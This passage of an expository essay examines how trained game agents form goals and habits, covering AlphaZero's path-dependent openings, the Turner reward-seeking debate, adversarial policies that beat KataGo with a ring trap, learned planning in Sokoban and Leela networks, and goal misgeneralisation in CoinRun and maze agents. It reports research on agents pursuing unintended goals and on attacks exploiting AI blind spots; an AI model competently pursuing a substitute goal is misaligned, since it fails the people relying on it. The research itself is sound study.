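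The most useful result for the fingerprint claim comes from the Ruy Lopez, a chess opening in which White's third move brings out a bishop to attack a black knight. Black's two main replies are to push the a-pawn one square or to bring out the second knight, which is called the Berlin Defence. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting points. Two of the trained networks gave the Berlin Defence priors of 92.8% and 88.9%, while the other two gave the pawn move priors of 89.2% and 85.8%.

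According to the team, there is no major theoretical difference between the replies. The aim of winning therefore does not explain why a particular network favours one of them, and a different random start could have reversed the preference. The preference is thus a clear trace of selection in habit and an example of path dependence, meaning that the result depends on the route training took and not only on what it finally rewarded.

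The search formula suggests why the preference lasts. If the two replies have the same value, their visit shares match the move priors, and training then fits the priors to those shares. Practice may strengthen the preference, because a network that usually plays the Berlin learns more about the positions that follow. Someone who studied only one of these networks might mistake its preferred reply for the best one. Training a second network could reveal the mistake if that network settled on the other reply.

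When McGrath and colleagues repeated their analysis of chess concepts, such as threats and king safety, on a second training run, the concepts developed in a very similar way. Many features of strong play seem to follow from the game itself, while chance differences in training seem to determine which of several similarly good options the network prefers.

Move priors also affect how far ahead the search can look. When they are nearly uniform, the simulations spread over many moves and no line gets very deep. As the network learns to rule out bad moves, the same number of simulations can follow the remaining lines further. McGrath and colleagues suggest that this is why AlphaZero seemed to learn short-term tactics before long-term positional play. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who took part in the study, observed this order of learning.

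To test this, they played networks from different stages of training against each other in sharp tactical openings and in quiet positional ones. They measured the results on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three-quarters of the time. The network from 64,000 steps led the one from 32,000 by 365 points in the tactical openings and by 343 in the positional ones. The 22-point difference fits the explanation but is too small to be strong evidence for it.

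### Errors in the value estimate

With more search, AlphaZero gives less weight to the move priors and more to the estimated values, but those values mostly come from the same network as the priors. A trace of selection can therefore survive any practical amount of search.

AlphaZero has some protection against bad estimates because it averages the estimates for all the positions it examined after a move. Silver and colleagues point out that errors tend to cancel in a large average. A traditional chess program assumes best play by both sides, so one badly wrong estimate can determine its choice. Averaging works when the errors are unrelated, but if the network overrates by 0.2 every position in which it has an attack, the average over 10,000 such positions is still 0.2 too high. Simulations that reach the end of the game would correct the error, but few do in the middle of a chess game.

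Kramnik noticed a problem of this kind in games between networks from different stages of training. The version from 32,000 steps overestimated its own attacks and got into losing positions. Its play is better explained by its trying to win and misjudging which attacks would work than by a liking for attacking, which an observer might have inferred. The misjudgement would then have carried over into its plans, as a blind spot would in the backgammon agent. Further training made later versions better at judging attacks.

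The training target can also preserve mistakes. AlphaZero learns from the results of games against itself. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), a study in which four leading grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's chess, describes it as trained to evaluate positions assuming optimal play, but "optimal" can only mean as good as its own play at the time. If a plan has a flaw that neither side ever finds, the plan keeps winning and the network keeps rating it highly.

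Resignation adds to the problem. To save time, the training runs that McGrath and colleagues studied let the program resign in 80% of games once its expected score dropped to 5% or less. When it resigns a position it could have saved, the game counts as a loss, which seems to confirm the mistaken estimate. The remaining 20% of games continue to the end and can reveal such mistakes, but only in positions that come up in those games.

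A program can play well and still make persistent errors. AlphaZero-style programs trained on Connect Four, where the correct result of every position is known, play well but not always perfectly. Go programs of this type have lost to a simple trap.

### Does AlphaZero pursue its reward?

The alignment researcher Alex Turner shares Douglas's view that a system trained on reward need not aim at it. In the 2024 essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner describes reward as a tool for controlling how strongly training updates a network, and says that no one had yet used it to train an AI system that intentionally seeks to maximise reward. Critics in online discussions have offered AlphaZero as a counterexample.

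They argue that AlphaZero searches for lines that end in a win, rather than merely repeating moves that earned reward in the past. The search scores finished games with the same numbers that training uses as reward. Given enough simulations, it would cover the whole game tree, and errors in the network's estimates would no longer affect the result. On this view, the network is only a store of precomputed results that saves time.

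The critics also point to how search programs play Go. A program that is ahead will give up territory to make the win safer, and one that is behind takes big risks. That makes sense if only the result counts, but would be strange if the program had come to value territory for its own sake.

Turner replied that searching with a learned estimate does not make the whole system aim at the reward. The system may instead aim at something that correlated with reward in training, such as winning, capturing pieces or something stranger. Turner would accept the critics' description if most of the optimisation came from searching over the reward itself, but does not think this is true of AlphaZero.

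The available measurements do not show how much of the optimisation comes from search. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) tested AlphaGo Zero with and without search in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. The network alone, which always played the move with the highest move prior, had an Elo rating of 3,055. With five seconds of search per move, the program's rating was 5,185. Taken literally, the 2,130-point gap means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the program with search.

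Search clearly adds a great deal to the program's strength, but it does not account for all of it. At the start of training, the same search method with an untrained network played at random. Until a game is nearly over, most simulations stop at one of the network's estimates, so the rating gap does not measure how much the program gains from searching over real results.

Part of the disagreement is about words. Turner lists winning as an alternative to reward, while the critics treat the two as the same thing. In AlphaZero, a win earns a reward of 1 by definition, and no move can increase the reward without improving the result. Turner has elsewhere defined a reward optimiser as a system that, if it had to choose between getting the reward and completing the task, would reliably choose the reward. AlphaZero never faces that choice, so its games cannot show whether it pursues winning or reward.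 The style of play in Go is evidence only that these programs pursue winning rather than territory.

The other part concerns what the program does when the network's estimates conflict with the real result, which depends on how much it searches. Suppose the rules of a trained AlphaZero-style Connect Four program are changed to require five in a row, as in the earlier example. Without further training, the search will score finished games correctly, but the network will still estimate unfinished ones as if four were enough. Near the end of a game, the simulations reach final positions, so the program should play for five. Earlier in the game, the old estimates would dominate and it would tend to build fours. With more search, it would start playing for five earlier in each game.

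The critics are right about unlimited search, as long as no move prior is exactly zero, but real searches fall far short of that limit. In its chess matches, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second, or 4.8 million in a minute. With 25 options at each turn, there are about 244 million ways to play the next six moves, three by each side. The network therefore has to select which small part of the tree is searched and estimate how good most of the positions in it are. When search is this limited, Turner is right that the system can choose moves based on something that was merely correlated with reward during training.

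AlphaZero has winning as a goal in the behavioural sense, at least in positions similar to those it trained on, since it adjusts its moves to whatever the opponent does and still wins. Experiments are needed to find out how well this holds elsewhere. One test, similar to spoiling a rat's food, would measure how much search the edited Connect Four program needs before it stops building fours.

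## Go programs beaten by a simple trap

KataGo is an open-source Go program that, like AlphaZero, learns by self-play and combines a neural network with tree search. By 2022 it was far stronger than any human player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent that amateurs could beat, yet it won 97% of its games against KataGo. KataGo kept missing a threat that a beginner can see. Its losses are a good test of whether an observer can tell a system that fails to reach its goal from one that has a different goal.

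### Training against a frozen opponent

Wang and colleagues kept KataGo fixed and trained a separate network, the adversary, to beat it, instead of using self-play. The adversary also used tree search, but its search took KataGo's moves from KataGo's network, whereas AlphaZero's search predicts the opponent's moves with AlphaZero's own network. The team could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights.

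The adversary started with random weights and would have lost almost every game against full-strength KataGo, so it played early, weak versions first. Whenever it won often enough, the team moved it to a stronger version, and later they gave KataGo more search.

When KataGo played without search, the first adversary exploited its tendency to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass in turn. KataGo controlled most of the board when it passed, but the computer scoring rules it had trained with gave it no points for areas that still contained the adversary's stones. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 sampled games. After its final move, its network predicted a win by 135 points on average, but it lost by 86. The team then blocked premature passes, and this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. But when they repeated the training against the patched program, the new adversary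 found a different weakness, which the original KataGo also had.

### The trap on the board

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones don't move once placed. Neighbouring stones of the same colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty removes the whole group from the board. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

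The adversary starts by placing a small group of stones for KataGo to surround. KataGo's surrounding stones form a ring, and the adversary slowly builds a wall around the outside. The ring now has enemy stones on both sides and is running out of liberties. KataGo could still save it by capturing some of those stones or connecting the ring to another group, but it usually does neither. The adversary then fills the last liberty and captures the ring, which is large enough to decide the game.

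In one game that the team's Go expert analysed, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. The adversary began the small inner group at move 20 and the encirclement at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a move that a player with only a few months' experience might have found. It played elsewhere, then continued for another 109 moves with no chance of recovering. In most of the adversary's wins, KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

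More search helped KataGo, but slowly:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|
| None (network alone) | 100% of 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% of 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% of 50 |
| 10 million | 72% of 50 |

With 4,096 simulations per move, KataGo already plays much better than the best humans. With 10 million, it takes over an hour per move on high-end home hardware. The adversary used 600 simulations per move, and training it took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo. But the adversary was a poor player in general, and earned a novice's ranking over more than 2,300 games on a public Go server.

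Without further training, the adversary also won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but the adversary's search still predicted KataGo's replies instead of those of its actual opponent, and even the best humans almost never beat these programs. Timbers and colleagues separately trained an adversary against a replica of AlphaZero. This adversary won 90% of games when the replica played without search and 65% when the replica ran 800 simulations per move.

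People can use the trap too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned it from the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot on the server, a version of KataGo. Pelrine even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone. For comparison, Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) reports that the world's strongest professional received a two-stone head start and extra time for an official match against KataGo in 2026. Other players have used the trap against Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and two more programs. Since people can learn the trap and use it against several programs, the weakness can't depend on one exact sequence of moves.

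### Why training left the gap

David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested that programs like it struggle to judge ring-shaped groups, which are normally very rare. Self-play can correct the network only in positions it reaches. It is unlikely to discover the trap by accident because the attacker first has to give up a large part of the board, which loses against any opponent who defends the ring.

Wang and colleagues checked that the ring itself was the problem by changing one or two stones to break it. The changes had almost no effect on the true score, the safety of the groups or the best next move, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the positions with and without the ring very differently.

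Before the attack, Jane Street's post about KataGo, *Updates and a New Run*, had already listed large-scale fights and certain unusual shapes as known weaknesses of otherwise superhuman programs. A much earlier version of KataGo often survived an early form of the attack, and the team's expert suspected it did so because it made many unnecessary defensive moves. Stronger versions made fewer of these moves, so training may have removed some accidental protection.

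The error carries over into search, as it did with AlphaZero's overrated attacks. Most simulations stop while the ring is still on the board, and only those that reach the capture, or nearly reach it, show the danger. If a search considered just five moves at each turn, there would be 15,625 possible lines of six moves and 390,625 of eight. When KataGo used 1,600 simulations, an early version of the adversary captured the ring about six moves after KataGo's last chance to save it. When KataGo used 10 million, the final version took about eight moves. Training against deeper search seems to have favoured traps that take longer to close.

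The team also retested KataGo on ten positions where it had missed its last chance to win with 1,600 simulations. With 500,000 simulations, it chose a winning move in eight of them. But in five positions from games it had lost with a million simulations per move, it still chose a losing move after a billion.

Self-play can also reinforce a mistake in positions it does reach. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) examines this in Connect Four and Chomp, a game where players take turns eating pieces of a chocolate bar. It compares self-play results with the correct result of each position and counts the positions where a player should have lost but won. Adding supervision to the training did not always reduce the number of such positions. The results cover only these two games.

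### Attempts to remove the weakness

In December 2022, Wu began starting about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions where the trap was already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of its 50 games against a new KataGo network running just 32 simulations per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against that network, and the adversary won 47% of games when the network ran 4,096 simulations per move.

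In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tested later KataGo networks that had trained on such positions for longer, along with two other defences. One alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer trained from scratch by self-play. A convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, which might make a large ring hard to recognise, while a transformer can relate distant points directly. With enough search, the transformer played at a professional level.

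All three defences did well against the original adversary. The table shows how they did against newly trained adversaries that used versions of the ring trap, when the defending program ran 65,536 simulations per move. The first figure comes from the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, and the others from Tseng and colleagues.

| Defence | Games the new adversary won |
|---|---|
| Training on trap positions, December 2023 network | 27% |
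| Training on trap positions, May 2024 network | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Transformer network | 78% |

The figures can't be used to rank the defences, because the adversaries were trained differently. The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, for example, another new adversary won 81% of games when the defended program ran 512 simulations, but only 4% when it ran 4,096. Still, the defended programs seem to have learned to handle particular rings without learning to judge rings in general. To a human player, the new traps differ little from the old ones.

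Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness in the December 2023 network. An adversary induced KataGo to give away two stones in a position where it needed to capture one back, but the rules forbade that capture because it would have repeated an earlier position. This adversary won 91% of games against KataGo with 512 simulations, though it did worse against deeper search. The rule against repetition rarely affects the best move in ordinary games, so training probably did little to make the network account for it.

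Because the transformer also fell for the trap, Tseng and colleagues concluded that convolution was not the cause and that self-play was a likely remaining one. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) complicates this conclusion. Ju and colleagues trained two networks on a million games between strong human players, with no self-play. Starting from positions with a ring already in place, the original adversary won 70% of 720 games against the convolutional network, but 24% against one that mixed convolution with transformer layers. So a network can have this weakness without self-play, and its design can affect how vulnerable it is. A shortage of rings in the training games, whoever played them, would explain the results better than self-play alone. But Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against their mixed network, and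 the other defences also looked good until someone trained new adversaries against them.

Results from other games support the idea that missing positions are the problem. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) studies small card games with added navigation tasks that make important positions harder to reach. It measures exploitability, which is how much the best possible opponent could gain. In the hardest version of one game, ordinary self-play learned nothing useful, while self-play that started some games from more varied positions kept improving. Without the navigation tasks, the varied starts made no difference. In a game chosen as a counterexample, the most extreme use of varied starts made play more exploitable.

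KataGo's public training run began switching to transformer networks in August 2026. These are stronger than its earlier networks, but the earlier transformer was defeated, so the switch may not have removed the weakness.

### A blind spot or a wish to lose?

KataGo's lost games could mislead an observer who saw no others into concluding that it was trying to lose. It builds the ring, ignores the encirclement and passes up a rescue that a beginner could find. Suppose the observer thinks that a strong player who wants to win would miss the rescue 1% of the time, and one who wants to lose would pass it up 90% of the time. After three such games, the evidence favours a wish to lose by 729,000 to 1. This comparison wrongly leaves out a player who wants to win but cannot judge rings. That player might also miss the rescue 90% of the time, in which case the three games do not help distinguish that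 player from one who wants to lose.

Other evidence distinguishes a program that misjudges these positions from one that is trying to lose. KataGo's search favours moves that its network rates as likely to win, and the network rates these positions as almost certain wins, so a program trying to lose would avoid them. KataGo also loses less often when it searches more, whereas more search should make a program that is trying to lose do so more often. Practice with ring positions also improved KataGo's defence, though the reward for winning stayed the same.

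The weakness is therefore a trace that selection left in KataGo's competence. Different training games would have changed it, and the aim of winning does not explain it. It is not goal misgeneralisation, in which KataGo would competently pursue some other outcome.

In the ring positions, KataGo does not adjust its moves to avoid losing, so a behavioural test that used only those positions would wrongly suggest that winning is not its goal. Giving it more search in the same positions is a better test, because this helps it predict the results of its moves without changing its goal. An engineer who thought KataGo's goal was to lose might change its reward, which was already correct, instead of giving it the practice with rings that it lacked.

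## Chess and Sokoban networks that learn to look ahead

AlphaZero and KataGo look ahead because programmers wrote a tree search for them. A few networks have learned to plan without any search code, which makes them direct cases of selection producing prediction. The clearest examples come from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so one push into a corner can make a level unsolvable.

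In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained networks on 900,000 randomly generated Sokoban levels, with reward but no world model or planning procedure. Their most reliable design has three layers, runs through them three times before each move, and carries its internal state from one move to the next. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99% of levels it hadn't been trained on.

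### Why good play was not enough

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. They expected a planner to cope with new situations, learn from little data and do better with more time to compute. Their network did all three. It was trained on levels with four boxes, but its success rate fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven. When the researchers made it stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, it solved about 5% more medium-difficulty levels.

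We can infer little about how a network plays from its success rate alone. A plain convolutional network solved 92% of the same levels and a deeper one 96%, while a system designed to plan with a learned world model solved 84%. A network might also solve most levels with a large enough collection of reflexes, each responding to a pattern of walls and boxes. These networks pass information between neighbouring squares, so extra time might help only because it lets that information travel further.

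Researchers had to examine the network's activations to find out whether it was planning. Activations are the numbers the network computes for a particular board, so they change with the input, unlike the weights, which stay fixed after training.

### Reading a plan and changing it

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some fact from a network's activations. It has to be simple, because a more complex one might compute the fact instead of reading it from the activations. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used probes to predict in which direction, if any, the agent will next push a box off a given square. Each probe received only the 32 activations a layer holds for that square, and it did far better than a similar probe that received the board itself.

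The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, formed routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels the network began with a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. The predicted plans also became more accurate when the agent had to stand still for five steps.

A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also edited the plans. They built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. Without edits, the agent takes the short route. They altered the activations to mark the short route as unused and the long one as the way to start. With edits to the last layer, the agent solved the level by the long route 98.8% of the time, and pushed the box the long way 80.6% of the time. Random edits of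 similar size succeeded 27.8% and 4.1% of the time.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a similar test on difficult standard levels. Their probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. Editing a box's planned direction changed its actual direction as intended in 49.3% of cases. The figure rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked without obviously trapping the box. Once the editing stopped, the network usually replaced a bad imposed plan with a better one.

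The same study explains why the agent often walks in a circle early in a level without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward by 0.1. The circling mostly gives the network time to finish its plan before it makes a push it cannot undo, though an observer might take it for confusion. The plan improves faster during these circles than at comparable moments elsewhere, and forcing the agent to stand still for six steps removes about 75% of the early circles. A version trained with the option to wait, at a smaller penalty than moving, replaced many of the circling steps with waiting.

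### How the Sokoban network builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism. The network has 96 channels, each of which holds one number for every square of the board. In many of them, a high number means that a box on that square will move in a particular direction. Planning then goes roughly as follows:

1. The network marks possible pushes next to the boxes and targets.
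2. Small sets of weights extend each mark by one square at a time, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. They extend straight lines more strongly than turns.
3. A wall produces a negative number, which the same weights carry back along the route. This erases the dead end and lets another route grow.
4. Where two routes require different pushes from the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one remains.

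These weights contain part of a world model, because they encode where a box ends up after a push. To test the third step, the researchers made the negative numbers at a wall positive, and the network planned a route through the wall. They also erased the stored contents of the 59 channels that hold routes, which lowered the success rate by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen route channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the difference is not just due to the number of channels.

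Four more networks, trained from different random starts, developed the same kinds of channels and route-extending weights. The basic planning method, unlike AlphaZero's choice of opening, does not seem to depend on chance in training. It may still depend on the network's design, which suits a method that spreads from square to square.

*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, published in October 2026, bases criteria for planning in trained agents on findings like these. The criteria include having activations that predict several steps ahead and revising routes that prove infeasible.

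### A future move in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is an open-source chess program modelled on AlphaZero. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied its network with the tree search switched off. The network has 15 layers and 109 million weights, and keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares. The team started with 900,000 puzzles that have a single winning move, and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved but a smaller, weaker version did not.

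In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its activations for h4 should affect its choice of the knight move, even though h4 plays no part in that move.

The researchers test this with activation patching. They run the network on the puzzle and on a slightly altered board where the winning move no longer works, for example because a piece has been removed. They then run the original puzzle again, but replace the activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered board. If the network now gives the winning move a much lower probability, it was using information stored at that square in that layer.

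In the tenth layer, patching the square where the player's second move would land lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any unrelated square averaged 0.55, which would reduce 50% to 37%.

The team also found a component that often carries information from the landing square of the second move back to that of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, cutting this single link, out of about 1.5 million of its kind, did at least as much damage as a drop from 50% to 18%. A probe identified the landing square of the player's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for one on a network with random weights.

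These results show look-ahead only in hard positions that Leela gets right. They also follow a single line of play, so they do not show that the network compares several. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) provides some evidence that it does. In puzzles with two promising lines, corrupting the squares that mattered to one line often made the network choose the other. Cruz also found traces of the player's third and fourth moves, though the fourth, which is seven moves ahead counting the opponent's replies, was hard to detect.

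The Sokoban network is stronger evidence than Leela that reward alone can produce a planner, because its training involved no search. Leela was trained to match the results of tree searches by an earlier version of itself, so it learned to look ahead by imitating a program that already did.

### What training left behind

Leela's intermediate layers sometimes choose a winning move, but the network then plays a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would choose if its later layers contributed nothing. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer chose the correct move but the final output did not. Nearly half of these puzzles end in checkmate, 87.3% involve a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network's final choice was a quiet move.

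Patching and probes showed that look-ahead was still working in these puzzles, and the network's value estimate favoured the position after the correct move in 97% of them. Sandmann and colleagues found that the late layers increasingly favour safe play. When they edited the activations to counteract this, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles. Most of the solutions are sacrifices, so an edit that favours aggression could be expected to help, but the experiment still shows that the preference for safety can determine which move the network plays.

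Neither the aim of winning nor the training target explains this preference. In these positions, the search that Leela learned to imitate would put almost all its weight on the winning move. Sandmann and colleagues suggest that safe play is a sensible rule in most positions Leela trained on, and that the network applies it too widely. That is plausible, but they showed the effect of the preference, not how training produced it. The case resembles that of the overtrained rat, which can keep pressing the lever out of habit even after learning that the food is bad.

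The Sokoban network has a different limitation. It trained only on 10-by-10 boards, and running it on larger ones required replacing its final stage. It then solved simple zig-zag levels up to 15 by 15 but failed on every larger one, however long it was given to compute. It failed because the routes in its activations fade after about 10 to 15 squares. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that maintain the routes by 1.2, the network solved zig-zag levels up to 25 by 25.

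The repair shows that the network already had a method for solving the larger levels, but its routes were too weak to last. The researchers think training made the weights only as strong as small boards required. Training the same network on larger boards would test this. The cause of Leela's limited depth is even less certain. It could be the training games or the fact that the network has only 15 layers.

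Another experiment found that the network does not always choose the route that earns the most reward. Each step reduces the reward, so a shorter route is better. The researchers planted two unfinished routes in the network's activations, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares from completion. The network chose the longer one. When the longer route needed three more squares and the shorter one needed two, it chose the shorter one.

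The network therefore seems to choose whichever route connects first, or the stronger route if two connect at the same time. On an ordinary board, shorter routes usually connect first, so this rule and the reward nearly always agree. Their relationship is like that between red objects and doors in the maze example, but here the agent still gets the box to its target, and the difference between the rule and the reward appeared only after the researchers planted the routes.

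Some other quirks show that the network plans imperfectly, but they have not yet been explained or traced to a particular part of its training. Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing an obstacle's shape can change which plan the network chooses, for reasons unrelated to the best solution. In one level, it keeps trying to put two boxes on the same target.

### Does training favour search?

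*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, a 2022 forum post, gives a reason to expect few learned planners. It argues that gradient descent tunes a network with a fixed amount of computation and memory, so whatever the network uses for search, meaning evaluating many candidates and returning the best, is unavailable for improving responses that don't need search. The post is answering the argument that training favours simple networks and that a search procedure with a goal is simpler than a long list of correct responses. It objects that a short program can still be very slow.

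The Sokoban results are compatible with this argument, because the post allows an exception for tasks with few shortcuts, such as randomly generated mazes, and Sokoban levels are similar. The network also builds a few routes in parallel, which then compete, and this takes much less computation than working through a long list of complete plans. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search, because they had found no sign that it assigned values to competing plans. Their later work on the mechanism found competition between routes.

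The circling agent weakens the assumption of a fixed budget, though. Each pass through the network takes a fixed amount of computation, but the agent can get more passes by delaying its first push. Training rewarded this delay when the benefit of extra planning outweighed the lost steps.

Chess is a harder test for the post because it has many patterns that reflexes could exploit. In a comment, the post's author expected that AlphaZero's network would not search by itself, but was unsure because the network is trained to imitate search. Leela's network is of the same kind, and it does look ahead, so it has more than reflexes. There is evidence that it considers more than one line, but not that it evaluates many candidates, so the author's expectation may still be correct under the post's narrow definition.

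John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objected to the definition, arguing that search means a general method for solving many kinds of problem and that good methods examine few candidates directly. The Sokoban planner does examine few candidates, but it is narrower than what Wentworth describes, and no experiment has shown that it can take on a new objective, such as keeping boxes away from targets.

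The 2025 Sokoban paper claims to settle whether there are mesa-optimisers, Hubinger and colleagues' term for agents with learned inner objectives. The network does compare possible routes internally and act on the strongest. Whether that makes it a mesa-optimiser by their definition depends on whether a route's strength counts as an explicit objective, since strength reflects both progress towards a target and incidental features of how the network computes, such as an advantage for straight lines.

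## Maze agents that keep valuing what they were first trained on

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues described a thought experiment about a maze agent that heads for red objects instead of doors. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) produced the effect in trained agents in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their best-known example uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gives the only reward, and throughout training it was at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still got past the enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

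### What the CoinRun agent was after

This counts as goal misgeneralisation because the agent stayed competent. If it had got stuck or died, it would have been a capability failure. The formal definition compares two probabilities of an agent's path through a new environment. The first is calculated as if the agent were pursuing a goal, and is averaged over many possible goals. The second is calculated as if it were following a fixed rule that has no goal, and is averaged over many possible rules. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the reward is low but the first probability is higher than the second.

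Langosco and colleagues tested the definition in a small grid world. They calculated a probability of 0.9999 that a policy which kept travelling to the goal's old square was goal-directed, and 0.07 for another policy, which got lost when they moved its starting point. The calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments, so they relied on experiments for CoinRun.

An agent that runs to the end of the level might be aiming for the wall there or just moving right. To find out which, the team made the wall permeable, and the agent went through it and kept going right all 114 times. But the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and seeing a coin made no clear difference to them. After training, the part that chooses actions had moving right as its substitute for the coin, while the part that estimates reward had being near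 the wall.

An agent that ignores the coin will often run into it on the way, so its success rate can make it look interested in coins. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, the standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only mean that the standard agent died or got stuck less often.

Another of Langosco and colleagues' mazes contained keys and chests. Opening a chest earned a reward and used up a key. The agent was trained in mazes with many chests and few keys, so it could do well by collecting every key it found. When keys were plentiful instead, it went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest, even though half the keys were useless. Collecting every key had helped only because keys were scarce in training, just as the human taste for sugar helped only because sugar was scarce.

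A little variety in training corrects much of the problem. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues varied the coin's position only within the rightmost 20% of each level, and the agent then found coins anywhere. According to *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), an agent can keep the wrong goal when training rarely includes situations that distinguish it from the right one, because pursuing the wrong goal then barely reduces the agent's average reward.

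### Training on one goal, then another

The CoinRun agent learned a single task. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studies agents trained on one goal and then on another. The agents are convolutional networks with 4.8 million weights, and each sees an image of a small random maze. Each training stage lasts 3 million steps and has one goal object, such as a red cross. Reaching the object gives a reward of 1 and ends the attempt, every other step gives a reward of −0.1, and an attempt lasts at most 200 steps.

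The goals were 12 objects, one for each combination of three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring). Brown and Young trained one agent on each object, then copied each agent eight times and trained each copy on a different red or black object. They left out blue second goals because red and blue each occupy one colour channel of the image, so blue would have given equivalent results. The first analysis covers these 108 agents, 12 with one stage of training and 96 with two. For a second analysis, they trained 190 more agents in mazes that also contained a distractor, an object with no effect on reward, for a total of 298 agents.

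Each test maze contained two objects. Brown and Young added a new colour, green, and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond, which gave 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. They tested every agent on every pair 100 times and recorded which object it reached first, if any.

Training had not settled which object the agents should choose. The first 108 had only seen one object at a time, and going to whatever object was in the maze would have earned them just as much reward. Their choices were still consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and modelled the chance of choosing one object over another as depending only on the difference between their scores. They fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. With near-ties excluded, they correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73% of held-out pairs,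 averaged over all agents.

The scores could not have predicted choices in the held-out pairs so well if the agents had often had circular preferences, such as crosses over rings, rings over diamonds and diamonds over crosses. This shows that the agents' preferences were mostly consistent, but not that the agents plan. It also doesn't test whether the scores can predict reactions to unfamiliar objects, because the objects in the held-out pairs also appeared in the pairs used for fitting.

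### What the agents preferred

Brown and Young averaged the scores of all objects sharing a colour or shape. Shape generally influenced the agents more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest effect and black, the colour of the maze walls, the weakest. The agent trained on a red cross fit the general pattern, preferring crosses to red objects. But there were exceptions, such as the agent trained on a red diamond, which strongly preferred red objects and had little preference for diamonds.

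Training on one feature could also change the value of another. In the model that Brown and Young later fitted to the choices, training on diamonds raises the value of circles but has almost no effect on the value of hollow diamonds, though a person would probably have guessed the opposite.

Agents trained in two stages kept much of what they had learned in the first. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, and also valued crosses. The same pattern appeared across the two-stage agents as a group, whether or not their two goals shared a feature. Nothing in the second stage discouraged the old preference, because the first object was no longer there to draw the agent away from the new goal.

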